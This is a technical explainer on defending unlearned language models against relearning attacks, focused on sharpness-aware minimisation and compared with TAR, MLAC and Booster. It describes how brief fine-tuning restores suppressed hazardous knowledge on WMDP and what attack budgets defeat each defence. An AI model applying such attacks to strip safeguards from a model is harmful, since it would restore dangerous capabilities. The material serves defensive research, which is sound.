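# Sharpness-aware minimisation and loss-landscape smoothness as defences against relearning in unlearned models

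## Unlearning, relearning attacks and the shape of the loss

Machine unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as though it had never seen certain data. For a large language model, the data might be someone's private records, a copyrighted novel, or papers on how to modify a virus. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch would achieve this, but it costs too much for a modern model. Developers instead train the finished model briefly to adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, hoping to remove the unwanted knowledge and leave the rest intact.

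Briefly training an unlearned model on a handful of the removed texts, or sometimes on unrelated texts, can often recover most of the removed knowledge. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) proposed a defence from optimisation research in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. They used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) to train the model so that the forgetting survives small changes to the weights.

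### The unlearning objective

An unlearning run uses two collections of text. The forget set holds what the model should lose, and the retain set is a sample of what it should keep. Each has its own loss, a number that training pushes down, and Fan and colleagues write the problem as a single minimisation over the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

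Here $\ell_f$ is the forget loss, which is low when forgetting succeeds, and $\ell_r$ is the retain loss, usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set $D_r$. The weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. With $\lambda$ near zero, the model may lose general ability along with what it is meant to forget, and with a very large $\lambda$ it hardly forgets at all.

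The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The crudest choice reverses the sign of the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the text $y$ after the prompt $x$. Normal training lowers the prediction loss. Gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, and gradient difference (GradDiff) does the same while lowering it on the retain set, so its full loss is minus the prediction loss on forget data plus a multiple of the prediction loss on retain data. Because minus the prediction loss has no lower bound, the optimiser can keep making the forget texts less likely indefinitely, which damages the model's other abilities. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that models under plain gradient ascent quickly fell to zero utility and produced gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

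Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats each forget text as an answer that a human judge disliked. It compares the current model with a frozen copy from before unlearning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\!\left[\log\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

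The ratio starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets, so the loss falls towards zero but never below it. The gradient equals that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, the weight is 1 at the start, about 0.54 when the text has become $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less likely, and about 0.013 at $e^{50}$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent.

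Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the hidden states, the lists of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer, rather than on the output probabilities. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives its forget loss as the squared distance $\|h(t) - c\,u\|^2$, summed over the tokens $t$ (word fragments) of the forget texts, where $h(t)$ is the hidden state, $u$ a random vector fixed in advance and $c$ a scale. Hazardous text thus produces noise partway through the network, while a retain term keeps the hidden states on harmless text near their old values. In the experiments of Fan and colleagues, RMU changes only layers 5 to 7 of a 32-layer model, whereas an attacker can change any layer.

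### What the benchmark scores mean

Most of the evidence on relearning comes from two benchmarks. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. To avoid publishing dangerous knowledge, experts wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to it or is closely related to it. The published version has 3,668 questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) splits into roughly 1,270 in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Researchers usually unlearn on related documents, such as biology papers, and use the questions only for scoring.

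Fan and colleagues define unlearning effectiveness as one minus the accuracy on these questions. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25% right and scores about 0.75. This is the practical maximum, because a model could score well above it only by identifying the right answers and avoiding them. Li and colleagues measured about 65% accuracy on the biology questions for Zephyr-7B-beta, the open model used in most of these tests, so it scores about 0.35 before any unlearning. The usable scale is therefore only about 0.4 wide, and a fall from 0.74 to 0.57 undoes more than two-fifths of the unlearning.

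Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would need, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. The first claim is less certain for unlearned models, because a model that only suppresses an answer gets the same low score as one that has lost it. Researchers also report accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in academic and professional subjects, to check whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge. Zephyr scores 58.5% before unlearning, and the NPO-unlearned version in Fan and colleagues' tests scores 44%, a large drop even before any attack.

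The other benchmark, *MUSE* (Shi, Lee and colleagues, 2024), covers copyrighted text, using BBC news articles (News) and the Harry Potter series (Books). Two of the properties they measure matter most here. For verbatim memorisation, they give the model the opening of a passage and compare its continuation with the real one. For knowledge memorisation, they ask questions about the content and compare the model's answers with the correct ones. Both comparisons use ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording and is reported here on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower scores are better on the forget set, while a high knowledge score on the retain set means the model is still useful.

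Random guessing does not keep these scores above zero, so unlearning can reduce them to zero. A model that outputs gibberish also scores zero, so the forget scores mean little without the retain score. On Books, NPO reduced verbatim memorisation from 99.56 to 0.00, and a relearning attack by Fan and colleagues raised it back to 67.52.

### Relearning attacks

A relearning attack is more training. Write $\theta_u$ for the unlearned weights and $\delta$ for the change the attacker makes to them. Fan and colleagues define the attack as

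$$\min_{\delta}\; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta \mid D_f')$$

where $D_f'$ is the attacker's data, in the basic case a small part of the forget set. The relearning loss is any loss that works against forgetting: the ordinary prediction loss will do, and so will the forget loss with its sign flipped. What a successful attack proves depends almost entirely on the choice of data.

Fine-tuning on a few forget samples measures how easily an attacker can restore the old behaviour, and restoring it takes very little data. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, one pass over 20 forget texts lowered the unlearning effectiveness of an NPO model from 0.74 to 0.57, and 60 texts took it to 0.37, nearly the level of the original model. Some of this apparent recovery may be new learning, since the attacker's texts may contain some of the answers to the test. It is hard to tell how much, because nobody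 has a good baseline for how fast a model that had truly lost the knowledge would learn it again.

Fine-tuning on unrelated data removes that doubt. News stories, school mathematics or film reviews cannot teach virology, so any virology that reappears was still in the weights. This test also covers accidents, where a customer adapts the model to some ordinary job and undoes the unlearning without noticing. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 everyday instruction examples after unlearning had reduced its score on the forget questions to 0%. The target knowledge returned under most of the unlearning methods. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a more targeted attack may still recover knowledge that fine-tuning on unrelated data does not.

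The held-out relearning test combines a strong attack with a guard against reteaching. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict idea of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights would look no different had the true answer been the other year. (Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.) Nobody can compute this for a real model, so they approximate it:

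1. They collect facts that do not help one to guess each other, such as the dates of unconnected events, and split them at random into a set $T$ and a set $V$.
2. They unlearn all of them.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on $T$ only, trying several learning rates and keeping the most successful.
4. They score the model on $V$.

In most runs, $T$ had 628 facts and $V$ had 157. The facts in $T$ carry no information about those in $V$, but if unlearning has trained the model to withhold facts in general, training on $T$ can undo this for both sets. As a control, Deeb and Roger ran the same fine-tuning on a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays never rose above 31.2%, not far from guessing.

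Their main measure is the recovery rate, which is accuracy on $V$ after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. For facts learned in pretraining, it was at least 88% for every method they tested, including GradDiff and RMU, at settings that reduced retain accuracy by no more than 5%. Guessing alone would give a recovery rate of about 38% if the original model gets 65% right. Even against that baseline, 88% suggests that much of the knowledge remained after unlearning.

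High recovery shows that the facts were still in the model, but low recovery does not show that they were gone, since a model could store each fact in a different place, and training on some would then not recover the others. Recovery also depends on how the model learned the facts. For the invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had added by fine-tuning, recovery fell below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is shallower and easier to remove. This is only one dataset, but the starting models in MUSE also learned their target texts through fine-tuning, so resistance measured there may overstate how well the defence works.

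A jailbreak, unlike relearning, leaves $\theta_u$ unchanged. The attacker searches for a prompt that draws the suppressed answer out of the model, which anyone with chat access can try. Relearning requires access to training. Someone who has downloaded open weights can fine-tune with any data, as often as they like, and keep the best result. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service can also upload data, but the provider runs the training and can inspect the data. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider could also apply unlearning after fine-tuning, before serving the customised model. A developer can't do this to weights that others have downloaded, so resistance to relearning matters most for open-weight models.

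Lynch and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Łucki and colleagues all showed in 2024 that brief fine-tuning could restore unlearned knowledge. Xiao and colleagues still found this problem in 2026. When they applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on a filtered set of WMDP cybersecurity questions fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, but it rose back to 54.6% in the held-out relearning test.

### The loss as a surface

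Each setting of a model's weights gives a value of the loss. With two weights, we can draw the loss as a landscape, with the weights as the position on the map and the loss as the height. A real model has billions of weights, too many to draw, but the same vocabulary applies. Unlearning moves the model to a point where the forget loss is low. Relearning moves it away from that point, and the defender cares about how quickly the forget loss rises along the way.

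The gradient is the slope: a list with one entry per weight, which together point in the direction of steepest climb. The Hessian describes the curvature, meaning how the slope itself changes from place to place. It is a square table of second derivatives, with an entry for every pair of weights. Sharpness, in the sense used here, is the largest rise in the loss within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

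$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell(\theta + \delta) - \ell(\theta)$$

A flat or smooth loss is one for which this number is small.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, has forget loss $0.1 + 50a^2 + 2b^2$, and unlearning has ended at $a = b = 0$, where the gradient is zero. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 4, so the loss curves 25 times as strongly along $a$ as along $b$. Moving $b$ by 0.1 raises the forget loss only from 0.1 to 0.12, while moving $a$ by the same amount raises it to 0.6. The sharpness at $\rho = 0.1$ is therefore 0.5, all of it due to the $a$ direction, which an attacker who follows the gradient will tend to find. If the coefficient of $a^2$ were 2 instead of 50, no step of length 0.1 could raise the loss by more than 0.02.

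In practice, unlearning runs stop after a set number of steps, often well before they reach a minimum of the loss. When they do, the gradient is not zero, so sharpness depends on the slope as well as the curvature.

Loss landscapes in this literature may show either the forget loss or the prediction loss on the forget set. Successful forgetting lowers the forget loss and raises the prediction loss, and a relearning attack does the opposite. Fan and colleagues train on the forget loss but plot the prediction loss, so a high value at the centre of their plots, where the unlearned model sits, is a good sign.

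On the forget set, GradDiff's forget loss is the negative of the prediction loss, so flattening one flattens the other. With NPO, once a text has become very unlikely, the fading weight shrinks the slope of the forget loss, by a factor of about 75 in the $e^{50}$ case above, but leaves the slope of the prediction loss unchanged. An NPO model can therefore have a nearly flat forget loss and a steep prediction loss at the same parameters, and ordinary fine-tuning follows the prediction loss.

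## The analogy with adversarial training, and where it fails

Fan and colleagues justify flattening the forget loss by analogy with adversarial training, a defence developed for image classifiers. An attacker can often fool an accurate classifier by changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The defence trains the classifier on such altered images with their correct labels.

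Madry and colleagues wrote this in 2018 as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_{w}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\, y_i\big)$$

For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the inner problem is to find the altered image $x_i'$, within distance $\epsilon$ of the original, on which the classifier $f_w$ has the highest loss. The outer problem is to adjust the weights $w$ to lower the loss on those altered images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the usual approach is to change the image slightly in a direction that raises the loss, pull it back if it has left the allowed range, and repeat. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) used ten such steps in its main experiments and allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range.

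Fan and colleagues keep this structure but let the attacker change the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r)$$

The inner maximisation now searches for the weight change $\delta$, with norm at most $\rho$, that does most to undo the forgetting, and the outer minimisation lowers the forget loss at the perturbed weights. The retain loss is still computed at the original weights $\theta$, because only the released model needs to be useful. This is SAM applied to the forget loss alone.

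| | Adversarial training | Unlearning with SAM | A real relearning attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | One input at a time | The weights | The weights |
| What the attacker wants | High loss on the correct label | High forget loss | Low prediction loss |
| Limit on the attacker | Distance $\epsilon$ from the original input | Distance $\rho$ from the unlearned weights | Data, computing time and the need to keep the model useful |
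| How the attacker searches | Usually several gradient steps | One straight step | As many gradient steps as the attacker likes |
| Who moves first | The defender | The defender | The defender |

The first two columns match well, and the order of moves is the same throughout. The analogy fails in the last column, where three of the five entries differ from what the defender trained against.

### An earlier use of worst-case weights

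Adversarial training had already used worst-case weight changes. Image classifiers trained on adversarially altered images tend to overfit. For example, one network resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports that the gap between training and test robustness tended to be smaller when the loss was flatter in weight space, and proposes training against worst-case changes to both inputs and weights. This improved robustness on test images.

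In that setting, though, the attacker alters only images, and the weight change is a training aid. The work is a precedent for the mathematics, but it offers no evidence that the method stops someone who can fine-tune the model.

Two of its details matter for unlearning. First, it limits the weight change $v$ in each layer $l$ in proportion to the size of that layer's weights, $\|v_l\| \le \gamma \|w_l\|$, because in many networks one can multiply a layer by 10 and divide the next by 10 without changing any output. Fan and colleagues use a single radius for all the weights they perturb, so two copies of the same model that differ only in how their layers are scaled could have different sharpness. Second, a flat loss helps only if it is flat at a good value. Early stopping gave the flattest loss of the methods compared but not the best test robustness, because the network had not yet learned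 to resist attacks well on the training images.

### The attacker's loss

Fan and colleagues derive their formula by setting the relearning loss equal to the negative of the forget loss, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowers the prediction loss. Whether this difference matters depends on the unlearning method.

With GradDiff, maximising the forget loss is the same as minimising the prediction loss, because one is minus the other. With NPO, the forget loss on any single text still rises exactly when the text becomes more likely and its prediction loss falls, but the two losses can change by very different amounts. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and unlearning has made a text $e^{50}$ times less likely. If an attacker then makes it $e^{20}$ times more likely, the prediction loss summed over the text falls by 20, but the NPO loss rises only from 0.13 to 0.97. A large recovery therefore adds little to the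 loss used in the defender's training. Over a batch of texts, the simulated attacker also concentrates on those the model has forgotten least, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do.

The analogy is weakest for RMU. An adversary can raise RMU's forget loss by pushing the hidden states away from the random vector in almost any direction, including towards different noise, and doing so need not recover the knowledge.

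Fan and colleagues' results fall in the same order. With SAM, unlearning effectiveness after an attack with 20 forget texts was higher by 0.20 for GradDiff, 0.13 for NPO and 0.03 for RMU. This is weak evidence that the mismatch is the cause, because GradDiff had more room to improve than NPO, and Fan and colleagues attribute RMU's weakness to its changing only three layers.

### The attacker's budget

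If the defender could solve the inner problem exactly, the forget loss would stay low for every weight change shorter than $\rho$, whatever data or optimiser had produced it. Better data would not help an attacker unless the attack moved the weights further than $\rho$.

Nothing keeps the attacker within $\rho$. For images, the limit $\epsilon$ has a rationale, because a change that a person can't see shouldn't change the label, and an attacker who needs the image to look normal has to stay within the limit. There is no equivalent limit for weights, since an attacker can change them a lot as long as the model still works afterwards. Fan and colleagues chose $\rho = 0.01$ because 0.001 gave little protection and 0.1 disrupted the unlearning, so the value reflects what the defence can tolerate rather than what an attacker will do. A single step of ordinary fine-tuning can move the weights further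 than 0.01.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, instead define the attacker's limit by compute, which is more realistic but much looser. They consider attacks of, for example, 500 fine-tuning steps, and exclude only attackers willing to use a significant fraction of the original training compute, since they could train their own model.

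The attacker also sees the released weights before deciding how long to train, while the defender must commit to a defence before release, as Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further*. They borrow a check from research on input attacks, which is to double the number of attack steps and confirm that the attack does no better. Extra steps eventually stop helping in attacks on images because the attacker has thoroughly searched the small allowed region. But when the attacker is changing weights, each extra step can move the model further from the region where the defender trained it to resist.

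### One step against many

SAM replaces the inner maximisation with a single step of length $\rho$ along the gradient. This finds the worst point only if the loss is close to linear over that distance. Fine-tuning recomputes the gradient after each step, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. A loss that hardly changes along the first gradient may still fall steeply a little further on.

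Booster, a defence against harmful fine-tuning by Huang and colleagues, also simulates one step, but with the attacker's real loss. As Zloczower and colleagues describe it, training penalises the drop in prediction loss on harmful responses after one simulated fine-tuning step of fixed length. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss $\ell_h$ and $\alpha$ the length of the step, the penalty is

$$\ell_h(\theta) - \ell_h\!\left(\theta - \alpha \frac{g}{\|g\|}\right) \approx \alpha \|g\|$$

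For GradDiff on the same texts, with $\alpha = \rho$, the drop in prediction loss that Booster penalises equals the quantity SAM adds to the forget loss, because the forget loss rises by as much as the prediction loss falls when both are measured at the same point. Booster would therefore correct the mismatch for NPO and RMU, but the attack it simulates extends no further than SAM's.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) had already simulated a longer attack in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to release models that are hard to adapt to a harmful task but easy to adapt to others. Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), simulates several steps of an attacker's fine-tuning and trains the starting weights so that the attacker's loss stays high. In a small test, MLAC largely prevented a BERT-style model from learning to identify people's gender, while the model could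 still learn to classify their professions. They found that simpler adversarial losses, without simulated fine-tuning, did little to make the attack harder.

Tamirisa and colleagues brought this approach to a model with 8 billion weights. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has the objective

$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

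Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated fine-tuning run and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ for a loss that is low when the safeguard has survived. Putting $\theta + \delta$ in place of $\text{attack}(\theta)$, and the forget loss in place of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$, gives the SAM version. Tamirisa and colleagues first unlearn the hazardous knowledge by an ordinary method, and then repeat the following loop 750 times:

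1. They pick an attack at random, with its own data and learning rate, and fine-tune the current model with it for 64 steps.
2. At intervals along the way, for example every four steps, they compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ and its gradient on a batch of forget texts that the simulated attacker does not train on.
3. They return to the weights from before the attack and apply the accumulated gradients there, together with the gradient of the retain loss.

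Strictly, the third step should account for how a change in the starting weights alters the whole attack. That would take a great deal of computation, so they ignore this effect and use each gradient as though it had been computed at the starting weights. Practical versions of SAM take the same shortcut for their single step.

The results depended heavily on the choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$. When Tamirisa and colleagues used minus the attacker's prediction loss, much as in MLAC, the model learned to make the attacker's loss explode during the first few steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low. Rewarding the model for keeping its predictions on forget texts close to random at every sampled point worked better. The failed version is a concern for SAM as a defence, because it shows that a model can learn to defeat the start of an attack without resisting the rest, and SAM tests only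 one point close to the start.

With the better loss, TAR resisted relearning well. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 26 attacks of 500 steps each on the version that had unlearned biology, and its average accuracy on the WMDP biology questions afterwards was 35.2%, compared with 64.9% for RMU under the same attacks and 70.5% for the model with no unlearning. Accuracy rose to 50.6% for MLAC, which they had adapted to language models.

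TAR also made the model less capable in general, lowering accuracy on the unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Its resistance depended on which attacks the defenders simulated during training. An earlier version had not been trained against attacks that combine harmless texts with forget texts, and two such attacks brought biology accuracy back to 58.7% on average. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a similar attack to the training, that average fell to 29.7%. When they extended one of the attacks to 1,000 steps, the outcome varied with the order in which the attacker shuffled the data.

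TAR also takes far more compute than SAM, as a rough count of gradients shows. Ordinary unlearning computes two gradients per training step, one for the forget loss and one for the retain loss. SAM adds a second forget gradient, which makes three. Fan and colleagues trained for 125 steps on WMDP, or 375 gradients. Each pass through TAR's loop takes 64 gradients for the attack, 16 for $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ if it is sampled every four steps, and one for the retain loss. Over 750 passes that comes to 60,750, about 160 times as many as SAM if the batches are the same size. It is also about 120 times as many as a 500-step attacker computes, although the defender only has to train once, while each attacker who starts from the released weights has to run a separate attack.

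A longer simulated attack increases resistance. Tamirisa and colleagues varied its length from 8 to 64 steps, and with each increase the attacker's loss stayed high for longer in a 1,000-step test. But a defender can't keep lengthening the simulated attack to match an attacker who only has to let a fine-tuning run continue.

### Where SAM sits among the defences

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning and sorted them by the form of their training loss. They put SAM-based unlearning in a group they call the robust-alignment basin, with the general form

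$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c(\theta)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ rewards safe and useful behaviour, $\mathcal{L}_c$ measures general capability, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes the defender prepares for. The changes may be to the weights or to the hidden states. Vaccine, for example, trains a model to keep refusing harmful requests while an adversary disturbs its hidden states. The formula fits Fan and colleagues only loosely, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ includes a capability term and they perturb nothing but the forget loss.

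TAR, MLAC and Booster belong to the look-ahead defences, which add a penalty $R$ on the model that a simulated attack produces:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

The other two templates do not search for a worst-case change or simulate an attack. Defences that remove harmful information scramble the model's hidden states on harmful text, which leaves less information for fine-tuning to use. RMU was not in the survey, but it works in much the same way. Coupling traps allow the harmful fine-tuning to succeed but are designed to make it ruin the model as well. One of these, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradient for harmful text opposes the gradient for ordinary tasks, so an attacker who fine-tunes on harmful text damages the model's performance on ordinary tasks.

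Basin and look-ahead defences are hard to separate. The look-ahead formula contains SAM as a special case, in which the simulated attack is one uphill step on the forget loss and $R$ is the forget loss itself. Zloczower and colleagues class one defence, AntiDote, as a basin method in their tables but discuss it as a look-ahead method in their text. It is more useful to think of SAM, Booster, MLAC and TAR as points on a scale of simulated attack length, from one step to 64.

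Their main argument applies to all four templates. Each defence is designed for a limited attacker, and nothing enforces the protection after release, so enough further training should weaken it. In their experiments, all 72 attacks on defended models made the model more harmful than it was at release.

### What a weak adversary can still achieve

SAM may still be useful against relearning, because a defence can be worth having if it increases the resources an attack needs, even when it can't prevent the attack. Henderson and colleagues set this as the goal for self-destructing models, and they distinguish between the data an attacker needs and the computing.

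Protection may also extend beyond the attack used in training. Training image classifiers against one-step attacks sometimes makes them resistant to attacks with many steps. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* found that one step was enough to choose a useful weight change, although the attacks it defended against altered only images. TAR, which is closer to the relearning case, simulated attacks of 64 steps, and the model resisted most attacks of 500. That is encouraging for short simulated attacks in general, but TAR checks the model at many points along a real fine-tuning path, and SAM has no comparable check.

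Fan and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how much more compute and data an attacker needs when SAM is used. NPO+SAM still had an unlearning effectiveness of 0.59 after three passes over 20 forget texts, while plain NPO was down to 0.57 after one, so the attacker needs at least three times the compute for the same result. The increase in data is smaller, since one pass over 40 texts lowered NPO+SAM to 0.50. These are real increases, but from a very small base. Henderson and colleagues wanted an attack to take more resources than training a model from scratch, and a few more passes over a few dozen texts take far less.

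The reply is more convincing for accidental relearning. A customer who fine-tunes a model on film reviews isn't looking for the direction that restores its knowledge of virology, and stops once the model can classify the reviews. SAM prepares the model for a weight change chosen to do the most damage. The customer's fine-tuning may move the weights much further than $\rho$, but most of that movement has little to do with the forgotten material, so a modest margin of safety could be enough.

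## How sharpness-aware unlearning works, step by step

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues introduced SAM in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to make image classifiers more accurate on new images. They proved that, with high probability, the loss on new data is no greater than the highest training loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights, plus a term that depends on the size of the weights relative to $\rho$. They then trained networks to minimise that highest loss, which reduced one network's error on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, from 2.2% to 1.6%.

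Fan and colleagues use the same procedure for unlearning, where the weight change represents an attacker's fine-tuning. Foret and colleagues did not expect anyone to change the weights after training.

### Finding the worst nearby weights

Let $g$ be the gradient of the forget loss $\ell_f$ at the current weights $\theta$, and $H$ its Hessian. Finding the exact worst point within $\rho$ would mean searching a space with billions of dimensions, so SAM replaces the loss with a straight-line approximation:

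$$\ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + g^\top \delta$$

The product $g^\top\delta$ can never exceed $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$, and it reaches that value when $\delta$ points the same way as $g$. The worst change of length at most $\rho$ is therefore a full-length step along the gradient:

$$\delta = \rho\,\frac{g}{\|g\|} = \rho v, \qquad v = \frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

Putting this back into the approximation gives

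$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} \ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|g\|$$

To first order, SAM adds a penalty on the slope of the forget loss. Training can lower the sum of the loss and the penalty by making the model forget more, or by moving its weights to a region where the forget loss is less steep.

Training needs the gradient of this sum. The gradient of $\|g\|$ is $Hv$, so the whole gradient is $g + \rho Hv$. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has around $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to store. Fortunately, SAM only needs the product $Hv$, and the gradient at the shifted weights already contains it:

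$$\nabla \ell_f(\theta+\delta) \approx g + H\delta = g + \rho H v$$

SAM therefore moves the weights by $\delta$, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights.

This involves a second shortcut. The shift $\delta$ depends on $\theta$, so the exact derivative of $\ell_f(\theta+\delta)$ also includes a term for how $\delta$ changes as $\theta$ changes. Foret and colleagues leave it out to save computation, and found in an initial experiment that including it made the results worse. Working it out gives, to leading order,

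$$\frac{\rho^2}{\|g\|}\, H\,(I - vv^\top)\,Hv$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The term is small while $\rho$ is small compared with the gradient, but it can become large where the gradient nearly vanishes. SAM with this term and SAM without it can therefore behave quite differently near a minimum.

The slope penalty $\rho\|g\|$ also only approximates SAM. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) compared SAM with training directly on the penalty in image-recognition tests. At large $\rho$, their accuracy differed significantly in networks with ReLU units, whose output has a sharp corner at zero, and differed less in networks with the smoother GELU units. Zephyr uses smooth units, so the penalty is probably a reasonable guide to SAM's behaviour in Zephyr at small $\rho$.

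### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of its forget loss is $(3, 4)$, and its Hessian is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. The first direction is 100 times as sharply curved as the second. With $\rho = 0.01$:

1. The gradient has length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.
2. The shift is $\delta = 0.01 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.006, 0.008)$.
3. The curvature adds $H\delta = (100 \times 0.006,\ 1 \times 0.008) = (0.6, 0.008)$ to the gradient.
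4. The gradient at the shifted weights is $(3.6, 4.008)$.

Ordinary training would use $(3, 4)$. SAM increases the push along the sharp direction by 20% and along the other by only 0.2%. The Hessian in this example is the same everywhere, so training cannot reduce the curvature. The extra push instead moves the model faster towards weights where the slope along the sharp direction is small. In a real network the curvature varies with the weights, and SAM may also reach weights where it is lower.

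Here the single step raises the loss by 0.0518, nearly as much as the worst change of length 0.01, which raises it by 0.0521. Near a minimum, the step falls much further short of the worst case. If the gradient were 100 times smaller, $(0.03, 0.04)$, SAM would take the same step $\delta$, because the formula divides by the gradient's length. That step would raise the loss by 0.0023, while a step of the same length almost entirely along the sharp direction would raise it by 0.0053.

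The radius determines how far SAM departs from ordinary training. For the original gradient of $(3, 4)$:

| $\rho$ | Shift $\delta$ | Gradient at the shifted weights | Its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 5.00 |
| 0.001 | (0.0006, 0.0008) | (3.06, 4.0008) | 5.04 |
| 0.01 | (0.006, 0.008) | (3.6, 4.008) | 5.39 |
| 0.1 | (0.06, 0.08) | (9, 4.08) | 9.88 |

At $\rho = 0.1$, SAM makes the forget gradient nearly twice as long. The retain gradient does not change, so forgetting counts for almost twice as much in the update, much as if the developer had halved the retain weight $\lambda$.

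### The training step

Fan and colleagues' algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of forget texts and a batch of retain texts.
2. Compute the forget gradient $g$ at the current weights $\theta$.
3. Shift the weights to $\theta + \rho g/\|g\|$.
4. Compute the forget gradient again at the shifted weights, and call it $\tilde g$.
5. Return to $\theta$ and compute the retain gradient $g_r$ there.
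6. Update the weights with the learning rate $\eta$: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(\tilde g + \lambda g_r)$.

The first forget gradient is used only to find the shift. Computing this extra gradient means each step takes about 50% more compute than in ordinary unlearning. The original SAM, which has a single loss, doubles the compute. When Foret and colleagues compared SAM with ordinary training, they ran ordinary training for both the standard number of passes over the data and twice that number, then kept the better result. By the same standard, 125 steps of NPO+SAM would be compared with about 188 steps of plain NPO.

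Both forget gradients come from the same batch, as in the mini-batch form of SAM given in *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025). Each training step therefore simulates a small attack on a few texts, and the next step starts a new attack on different texts instead of building on the last one.

### What the shift does to NPO and GradDiff

For a single text, SAM divides the NPO gradient by its length, so NPO's fading weight cancels out of the shift $\delta$. This shift, which simulates the attack, therefore points in the same direction as the attacker's first step of plain gradient descent on the prediction loss, even though the defender uses a different loss. The two directions may differ once a batch mixes texts that the model has forgotten to different degrees.

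The shift also slows the fading of the weight. Suppose unlearning has made a text $e^{50}$ times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight is then 0.013, and NPO has almost stopped pushing the text down. If the shift makes the text $e^{10}$ times more likely, SAM computes the weight as if the text were only $e^{40}$ times less likely, which gives 0.036. NPO+SAM then pushes the text down 2.7 times as hard as plain NPO, not counting the effect of any change in the gradient's direction. Some of the gain from SAM could simply come from forgetting each text more thoroughly.

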